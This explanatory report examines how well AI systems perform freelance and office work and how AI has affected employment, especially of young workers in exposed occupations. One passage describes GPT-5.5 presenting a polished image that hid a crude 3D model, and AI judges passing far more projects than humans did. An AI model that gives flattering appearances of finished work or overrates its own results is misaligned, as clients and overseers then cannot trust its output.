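The Remote Labor Index, built by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety with Scale Labs, tests AI on complete freelance projects. In one project, the client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, as a 3D model and as photorealistic images. In another, the client supplies a voice recording and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with those a paid professional delivered, and a project counts as automated only if a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

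At the launch in October 2025, the best system automated 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a slightly higher 16.1 percent for the best system that month. Part of the rise comes from better equipment. Each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until they improved or the budget ran out.

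Fable 5 would probably no longer be the best on the index, which includes some computer-aided design work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September, reports a score of 95.9 percent on a test of such work where Fable 5 scored 67.5 percent.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval and 6.3 percent on the index. Some of the gap comes from the type of work, since GDPval consists largely of documents and spreadsheets while the index includes a lot of 3D modelling, video and audio. Some of it comes from the number of parts in a project that must all be acceptable. Suppose a project has ten parts, an AI does each part acceptably 85 percent of the time, and one bad part spoils the whole, as in the O-ring model. If the failures are independent, the client accepts about 20 percent of the projects (0.85^10). An agent that finds and repairs its own mistakes will do better,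 which is why the critic helped.

Several other tests fall between these two. The *APEX Benchmarks* from Mercor, which sells expert-made training data to AI developers, include tasks that take a banker, lawyer or consultant several hours. OpenAI reports results for Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields, and for AutomationBench, in which an agent must complete a process across several business applications.

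| Test | What the AI has to produce | Score | Model and date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One office document, as good as a professional's | 84.9% | GPT-5.5, April |
| APEX-Agents | Several hours of work in banking, law or consulting | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, September |
| Agents' Last Exam | A long professional workflow | 59.3% | GPT-6 Astra, September |
| AutomationBench | A process across business software | 41.4% | GPT-6 Astra, September |
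| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project a client would accept | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5, July |

The tests use different scoring rules, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Scores are also rising fast. OpenAI's best score on AutomationBench rose from 18.1 percent in July to 41.4 percent in September.

Even the freelance projects are simpler than a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for the research group Epoch AI. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A system could score 100 percent on all three and still be unable to replace someone who has to work from incomplete requests from several colleagues.

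### Success and autonomy in everyday use

Anthropic (2026) studied tasks that people gave Claude in November 2025, whereas tests use tasks that researchers choose. Claude read anonymised conversations and estimated whether each task had succeeded. It succeeded at most tasks, but less often at those that would take a person longer. In requests that came through companies' own software, the success rate fell to 50 percent for tasks that would take a person about three and a half hours. In ordinary chats, it fell to 50 percent at about 19 hours. People in a chat can split a long task into pieces and correct each one, and they also tend to bring tasks they expect to work.

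These estimates are probably too generous, because an AI system graded the work. The Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, after adjusting the judge to agree with human evaluators on older models. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans had passed 6.3 percent. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 percent and 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was meant to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI judges can't reliably operate the software needed to do so.

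On the index's freelance projects, AI did no worse on work that takes people longer. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some programming that takes a person hours. The time a task takes a person is a reasonable guide to its difficulty for AI within one kind of work, such as software, but a poor one across a varied job.

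Anthropic also measured how much people hand over. In November 2025, 45 percent of chats were automation, in which people hand over whole tasks, and 52 percent were augmentation. Automation had risen from 41 percent in January 2025 and augmentation had fallen from 56 percent, but the shift was uneven, with automation briefly overtaking augmentation in August. In companies' own software, automation dominates.

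How much an assistant does on its own depends on the product as well as the model. Anthropic's data from spring 2026 include Claude Code, an agent made for programmers. A typical chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human instruction. The difference in autonomy was smaller, but still present, when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model. An employer can therefore increase automation by moving staff from a chat window to an agent, without waiting for better AI.

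Anthropic asked about 9,700 regular users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, both today and in the coming year. Nearly six in ten chose a higher range for the coming year, and over a third expected AI to manage most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The respondents are far from typical workers, since about 30 percent have computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees.

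### Experiments with workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of an assistant in a real workplace, is now mainly of historical interest. It followed more than 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI tool in stages during 2020 and 2021. The tool suggested replies, and the agent decided whether to send them. Agents with the tool resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour than those who did not yet have it. Novices and less skilled agents gained about 30 percent, while the most experienced barely got faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The tool had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so it gave newcomers phrases and solutions that veterans already knew.

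Consultants showed a similar pattern with GPT-4. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave the model to a random subset of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, work quality rose by 43 percent among consultants who had scored below average beforehand and by 17 percent among the rest. On one task that the researchers designed to be beyond the model, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

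An early 2025 study of experts by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got a very different result. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. This is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of workers' own estimates of the time they save, which many surveys rely on.

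METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits saved 4 percent, which could also be chance. METR thinks both figures understate the saving, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment left out some of the work where AI helps most. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore no guide to current tools, but METR's data cannot give a precise figure for the speed-up.

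A randomised trial published in January 2026 suggests that beginners do not always benefit from an assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Those with a chat assistant were not significantly faster than those without one, and they learned less about the library. Some spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. The trial is small and used a chat assistant, so it is weak evidence about agents that write the whole program.

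The older experiments support the claim that novices gain most when an assistant supplies knowledge they lack. But people who have done the work for years find it easier to set an agent's goal and check its result, which could shift the advantage towards experts. METR's experiments included no novices, so they can't show whether this shift occurs.

### What the employee is still needed for

OpenAI found that models completed tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster and more cheaply than professionals, but that figure leaves out all the work a person does before and after. The research paper, *GDPval* (2025), also considers professionals who oversee the AI's work. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends that firms divide the full cost, including employees' time, review, retries and rework, by the number of tasks that meet the standard.

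A simple calculation shows how much depends on checking. Suppose a report takes an employee *H* hours to write and *R* hours to check, and the assistant's version is good enough with probability *p*. If the employee checks every report and rewrites the bad ones from scratch, the average time is *R* + (1 − *p*)*H*. The assistant saves time only if *p* is greater than *R*/*H*. For a four-hour report, the averages are:

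| Share of AI reports that are good enough | Checking takes 1 hour | Checking takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 50% | 3.0 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 85% | 1.6 hours | 3.6 hours |

At 85 percent, the assistant saves 60 percent of the employee's time if checking is quick and only 10 percent if it is slow. An accountant can compare a total with the bank statement in a minute, but a lawyer checking a legal argument may have to read all the cases again. The calculation also assumes that the employee catches every error, and many of the consultants using GPT-4 did not. An assistant comes closest to replacing someone in work where mistakes do little harm, because the firm can skip the checks.

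An assistant may also lack access to the employer's systems, as with the chatbot that could not open the restaurant's bookings. Connecting an agent to them takes time and creates security risks. OpenAI leaves GPT-6 Astra switched off in large companies' accounts until an administrator enables it. Such obstacles may partly explain why ability alone is a weak predictor of use. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), departments where a new model improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of advanced models faster. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.34 across 19 departments, which could be chance with so few departments.

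Much of what an employee knows is not in any file. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that sells data to AI developers, describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit. It did not mention that she would lose the exemption around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. Anna had not asked about that, but a good adviser would have warned her. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in GDPval, where the instructions already say that a legal brief is needed. In practice, a lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding whether to write one. Agents may get better at this as firms give them more records to read, though some of the knowledge is never written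 down.

Finally, someone has to answer for errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm that lets an assistant act alone therefore carries the whole risk, and many firms will want an employee to approve anything expensive or hard to reverse. But one person can approve the work of several AI assistants. Where the law requires an accountant's signature, for example, a firm must keep an accountant but could still cut the juniors who used to prepare the file.

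## Have exposed jobs shrunk?

In the United States, total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has not fallen. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations has dropped since late 2022, mainly because firms have hired fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of the drop AI has caused, because higher interest rates, remote work and the end of a pandemic hiring boom affected many of the same jobs in the same years.

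### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and since updated with data through June 2026. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. The study follows the same firms every month from January 2021, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a time. The researchers matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by Eloundou's exposure scores.

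Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed group, it rose by about 4 percent. Both figures somewhat overstate job growth in the economy because the sample excludes firms that closed during the period. Still, they show no sign of widespread job losses.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent, to 0.89 of its starting level. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent, to 1.10. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, they would also have reached 1.10, so the shortfall is

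1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19 percent.

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it is still widening. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and 16 percent, which news stories still quote. Those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

The 19 percent is a gap between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of a customer service representative also widens the gap, by lowering employment in the exposed occupations and raising it in the less exposed ones. The two exposed groups held 57 percent of this age group's jobs in 2022. Their decline therefore took about 6 percentage points off young people's total employment, while growth elsewhere added about 4, leaving the total 1.9 percent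 lower.

Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly tracker, which uses the same data, shows that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen substantially while the number over 35 has grown. Customer service shows a similar split. Experienced employees work in the same occupations, often for the same firms, so a general slump in those occupations should have hurt them too.

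Firms have reduced staff numbers mostly by hiring less. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A firm that stops replacing juniors who leave will shrink its junior staff within a few years without dismissing anyone. This hurts applicants, who aren't included in counts of layoffs. Base pay has changed almost as much in exposed jobs as in others, though the payroll data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of these occupations.

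Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude (automation) from those where they mostly work with it (augmentation). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of automation. Augmentation was not linked to a similar decline among young workers, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where augmentation was common. The researchers consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting jobs. They suggest that assistants replace knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and make knowledge gained through practice more valuable.

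The explanation is less certain than the pattern. The link between taught knowledge and slower hiring of young people is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for how many people in an occupation have degrees. The automation measure also comes from one company's customers, and Yin and Ogut found that using a different company's data can greatly change an employment estimate.

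### Other explanations for the decline

A slump in technology hiring, the most obvious alternative explanation, seems to account for little of the estimate. Software firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023, but the estimate hardly changed when the researchers left out computer occupations and shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

To test the other explanations, the researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for each explanation in turn. These figures come from a somewhat different sample and comparison than the 19 percent figure.

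| Adjusted for | Change in employment, ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | Very unlikely |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | Very unlikely |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | Very unlikely |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | Possibly |
| All three together | −8.0 points | Yes |

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher rates usually slow hiring. The table adjusts for this using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. The most sensitive jobs are in fields such as construction, where exposure to AI is low, so the adjustment makes almost no difference. However, the estimates come from the years before 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that make goods, so they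 may miss how higher rates affected software companies and consultancies in 2022.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate more than any other adjustment, cutting it in half. This may be because something else went wrong for graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, in which case the unadjusted figure includes an effect that AI didn't cause. Or it may be because AI is best at the kind of work people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. The researchers therefore give the two figures as a range.

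Their further checks are inconclusive. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed, and this difference extended to workers up to age 30. Poor schooling of graduates can't explain that. But in occupations where more than 70 percent have a degree, young people's employment fell generally, and exposure to AI made much less difference.

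The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is the more likely cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The same report cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done from home, perhaps because beginners are hard to train at a distance. But the Stanford study found that young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, however, found from online career profiles and job advertisements that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. The two causes may be connected, since firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt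 generative AI.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, when people could do many of them from home. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. By November 2022 it had fallen back to roughly its pre-pandemic level, and it has since fallen by about another 17 points. If the decline were only a correction to the pandemic boom, it should have stopped in late 2022, but it has continued for more than three years since then.

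In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note published in February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared more and less exposed young workers in the same firm in the same month, to rule out causes that affect the whole firm. They found that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes explain at least part of the earlier drop. A 2024 start is more plausible, since few employers were making serious use of assistants within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

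*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in January and revised in October, is a more direct challenge. It uses monthly unemployment benefit claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. That risk is normally much lower in exposed work, such as computing, than in construction. The difference shrank quickly from early 2022, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. But the risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise months before ChatGPT's launch and levelled off afterwards.

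Frank and colleagues also found that the shrinking difference closely follows the central bank's interest rate. In a statistical model that leaves out interest rates, exposure appears to do great damage after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When interest rates are included, that apparent damage almost disappears. This contradicts the Stanford result on interest rates because the two teams used different methods. The Stanford team asked whether exposed occupations are the kind that used to suffer when rates rose, while Frank and colleagues asked whether exposed occupations did suffer while rates were rising. The second approach can pick up effects specific to 2022, but it can also attribute to interest rates the effects of anything else that happened in those years, including the spread of AI.

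Benefit claims also miss the group whose hiring has fallen most, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. To cover them, the researchers analysed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. The researchers then looked at millions of course syllabuses. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that language models can handle found their first jobs sooner, and earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations. This is evidence against the idea that AI has made such an education worthless.

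The paper makes a good case that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but it says less about why the decline has continued. The LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024, whereas the Stanford gap grew from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026, after interest rates had begun to fall. Frank and colleagues also point out that language models have improved steadily and that employers act on what they expect AI to do, so no single date separates the years before AI from the years after it. This weakens any argument based on timing, including their own.

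### Is the payroll sample typical?

The Stanford sample, drawn from ADP's clients, has a larger share of large firms and manufacturers than the American economy as a whole, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. If young people who once joined big companies now join start-ups, the sample will show fewer jobs for them even though they are still employed.

The researchers checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey it fell by only 2.2 points, a fall small enough to be chance. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, with falls of 23.1 and 21.3 points. But in education, health and public administration,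 the payroll data show a fall of 7.4 points and the survey shows a rise of 24.5.

Offices in the private sector may have cut back on young staff while hospitals, schools and government agencies hired many of them. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the 2024 survey, which affected that sector in particular, and without the weights the overall gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points. So the direction of the Stanford result probably holds for the country, but 19 percent is likely too high as a national figure.

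The monthly Current Population Survey, a smaller government survey, also shows a modest change. Among workers aged 20 to 24, the share employed in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, according to the Dallas Fed. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) summarize the same research in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* and attribute the drop mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, as someone leaving college does. Layoffs explain little of it. A Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, which the Stanford team cites, finds a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records.

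### What has happened to unemployment

Hiring can fall without raising unemployment, because people may take other jobs, stay where they are or go back to college. Anthropic chose unemployment as its main measure in March 2026 because someone who wants work and can't find it is the clearest sign of harm. It found that the gap in unemployment rates between the most exposed workers and those with no exposure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The test could have detected a change of about one percentage point, but it could have missed a smaller one. A recession among office workers on the scale of 2007 to 2009 would have been detected, since it would have doubled the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3 to 6 percent.

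Anthropic did find a change in the hiring of young workers. About 2 percent of them start a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that figure has held steady, but the rate for the most exposed occupations has dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, that rate is 14 percent below its 2022 level, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 saw no such drop. The result agrees with the Stanford finding and comes from a different source, but that source is a survey, and surveys record job changes with a good deal of error.

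The unemployment picture had worsened somewhat by November 2026. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland), reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are not leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but those who are out of work take longer to find a new job. An experienced employee in an exposed occupation may therefore be no more likely to lose their job than before, but considerably worse off if they are laid off.

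This is part of a wider slowdown. Economists at the Richmond Fed attribute almost all of the recent rise in US unemployment to people taking longer to leave unemployment. Their colleagues Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that job finding has fallen most among people from highly exposed occupations who are strongly attached to work. But that group is too small to explain the national trend, and less exposed workers account for about half of the decline in job finding since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

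SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, puts the unemployment rate for recent graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the reason, since unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. This is a fair point about the overall trend, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect on graduates. The Dallas Fed's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) concludes that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

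Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to examine graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when assistants were in wide use at work and a new class was looking for jobs. Graduates' unemployment is always nearly two percentage points higher in those months, so Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with previous summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them added almost two points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

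Fairlie and Wu's result may differ from Kaymak's because the two studies compare different people. Fairlie and Wu compare all recent graduates with other groups, so their average combines nurses and engineers with would-be programmers. Kaymak compares occupations, and the survey records an occupation only for unemployed people who have worked before. A modest rise in unemployment in exposed fields could therefore show up in Kaymak's comparison but be too diluted to see in Fairlie and Wu's. Fairlie and Wu also looked at occupations and found some sign of higher unemployment where remote work is common, which supports Deming.

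There are also hints of layoffs in a few places. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows the state's claims for unemployment benefits. The Stanford team describes its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Frank and colleagues list California and Washington among the few states where the risk of unemployment in computing rose after ChatGPT's release. Technology companies are a large part of both states' economies, so the cause could be AI or the industry's own troubles.

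The Yale Budget Lab examines whether the mix of occupations is changing, reasoning that any major disruption would move people from some kinds of work to others. In 2025 it found no remarkable change. That is reassuring about the workforce as a whole, but workers aged 22 to 25 are such a small part of it that their difficulties would hardly affect the overall mix.

### Two Danish studies with different answers

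All the American studies compare exposed occupations with others, without data on which employers use AI. Denmark's official records cover every employee's pay and hours each month, and researchers can link them to surveys of who has adopted AI. Two teams have done so, with different results.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. It tested whether chatbot users had fared differently from similar workers who don't use chatbots by comparing how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences.

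Since ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings and hours have followed the same course as non-users', and the data rule out an average effect above 2 percent in either direction through December 2024. This holds even for people who use a chatbot daily or say it saves them more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users, and other users about 4 percent more, but both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

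Workplaces that encourage chatbots also show no difference in total hours, again within 2 percent. As in the United States, young people's share of jobs fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8 percent. Workplaces that encourage chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of that decline, less than a quarter. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated this by multiplying the largest decline at those workplaces that their data allow, a third of a percentage point, by the share of workplaces that encourage chatbots, 43 percent.

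The work itself did change. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used one and 28 percent used one daily, compared with about 40 percent and 7 percent where employers did nothing. About 17 percent of users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8 percent at workplaces without them. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, which helps explain why hours did not fall. Users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But people often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots may explain little of that difference.

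The second study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023. The economists projected each firm's employment from its trend in 2021 and 2022, then compared how far adopters and non-adopters in the same industry had departed from their projections. Adopters' employment was 6 percent further below projection than non-adopters' after two years, and 11 percent further below by late 2025.

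The whole gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 percent below its earlier trend because they hired less. Wages did not change. Across all adopters, employment was 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations, compared with 7 percent in other jobs. Large adopters kept total employment on trend but shifted some jobs out of exposed occupations. So far these changes are too small to affect Danish employment as a whole.

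| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Workplaces that encouraged chatbots by late 2024 | Firms that first reported AI use in 2023 |
| Compared with | Workplaces that did not encourage them | Firms that reported no AI use |
| Data end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Change in employment | None above 2% | −6% after two years, −11% by late 2025 |

The extra year of data explains only part of the difference, since Bonin and colleagues already find a 6 percent gap after two years. Firm size probably matters too. If only small employers cut back, a study of all workplaces may find little change. The comparison groups also differ. Many workers use chatbots even at workplaces that don't encourage it, so Humlum and Vestergaard compare heavier use with lighter use. Bonin and colleagues compare early adopters with firms that say they use no AI. This contrast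 is sharper, but both kinds of firm are unusual.

The central bank study projects firms' growth from only two years, 2021 and 2022, during the recovery from the pandemic. If firms that later adopted AI had been growing unusually fast, they would probably have slowed down anyway, and the gap would widen steadily, as it does here. The much larger fall in exposed occupations suggests that this is not the full explanation. The estimates also depend on method. In June, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, had put the two-year fall at 8 percent, or about 14 percent when they reweighted non-adopters to resemble adopters more closely. They do not claim that AI caused the decline, because a firm may adopt AI and restrain hiring as part of the same plan to cut costs.

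Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues tried to get around that problem using data on more than 12,000 firms across the European Union. They predicted each firm's use of AI from the adoption rate among similar American firms, which a European manager's plans can't influence. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent and did not reduce employment. Their working paper dates from January 2026, so it covers an early period, as Humlum and Vestergaard's does.

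### How much of this did AI cause?

Nobody has run an experiment that gives AI to some firms or occupations at random and not to others, so every estimate depends on a comparison that could mislead. Comparing exposed occupations with others also captures the effects of whatever else happened to office work after 2021. Comparing adopters with non-adopters avoids some of that, but an employer that stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year counts as a non-adopter if it hasn't bought any AI yet. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible reason for the decline in young people's jobs. In that case, AI would be a cause of the decline even though adopting firms looked no different from the rest.

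No single rival explanation accounts for the whole American pattern. Interest rates have come down, but the gap has kept growing. The pandemic boom had already reversed by late 2022. Remote work doesn't explain the fall among bank tellers and receptionists, and poor schooling doesn't explain the fall in exposed jobs that need no degree. But several explanations can be true together, and when the Stanford team adjusted for interest rates, remote work and education at once, the remaining 8-point gap could have been chance.

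AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed occupations since about 2024, on top of a decline that began for other reasons. Several kinds of data agree on the direction, and the link with automation and the lack of a similar decline among older colleagues are hard to explain without an effect from AI. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the American evidence is compatible with anything from a few percent to the high teens. There is no good evidence yet that AI has reduced total employment or average pay in any country studied here.

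Even the highest estimate concerns a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford sample in 2022, and 57 percent of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. If AI had caused the entire shortfall, the loss would be slightly less than 1 percent of all jobs at those firms. But the missing jobs are the ones that people leaving college to look for work in customer service or software would have applied for.

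## Are employers cutting staff because of AI?

Some employers are cutting staff because of AI, but their announcements are a poor guide to how many. Between January and November 2026, US employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 total is about one in five of the cuts they announced, but fewer than one for every hundred layoffs in the country. An employer may name AI because software now does the work, because it expects software to do the work later, because it needs the money for AI, or because AI sounds better than the real reason.

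### How the count works

The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. It began listing AI as a separate reason in 2023, according to its *Challenger Report* (2026) for June. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports 214,218 cuts attributed to AI since then, and two thirds of them were announced this year.

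Nobody checks the reasons employers give for the job cuts they announce. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that explains economic statistics to traders, also warns that the count of announced cuts does not separate those planned for the near future from later ones. An announced cut can be an empty post that the employer no longer plans to fill, and some announced cuts never happen.

| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
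|---|---|---|---|
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's abilities did not change enough between May and November to explain these swings. The monthly figure depends mostly on which large companies announce cuts that month. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, naming AI among the reasons. The company is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. This plan therefore probably accounts for much of November's AI total, although many of the jobs will not be cut for years.

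The US government's survey, which counts layoffs that have happened, recorded 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). Employers have attributed an average of about 13,000 cuts a month to AI this year, equal to 0.8 percent of that number. The cuts they attributed to AI in May, the record month, equaled 2.4 percent.

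Challenger's list misses most layoffs, so the true share could be higher. All the cuts it counted this year, for any reason, equal about 4 percent of official layoffs. But large technology companies are the most likely both to use AI heavily and to make the news when they cut staff, so the one-in-five share is not a reliable estimate for the restaurants and building firms that the list misses.

Layoffs have not risen overall either. The official layoff rate was 1 percent in October, close to its historic low, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Vacancies in finance and insurance rose by 162,000 that month. Insurers then announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly figure on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Employers in an industry can advertise more jobs while cutting staff if they want different people from the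 ones they are letting go.

Economists at Goldman Sachs, who keep a similar count, recorded 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. As Lichtenberg notes, such counts leave out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which account for most of the decline in young people's jobs. Goldman uses a statistical model to try to include these losses, and in June it estimated a net effect of about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries AI affects. It also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than expected from the earlier trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off customer service agents could take one.

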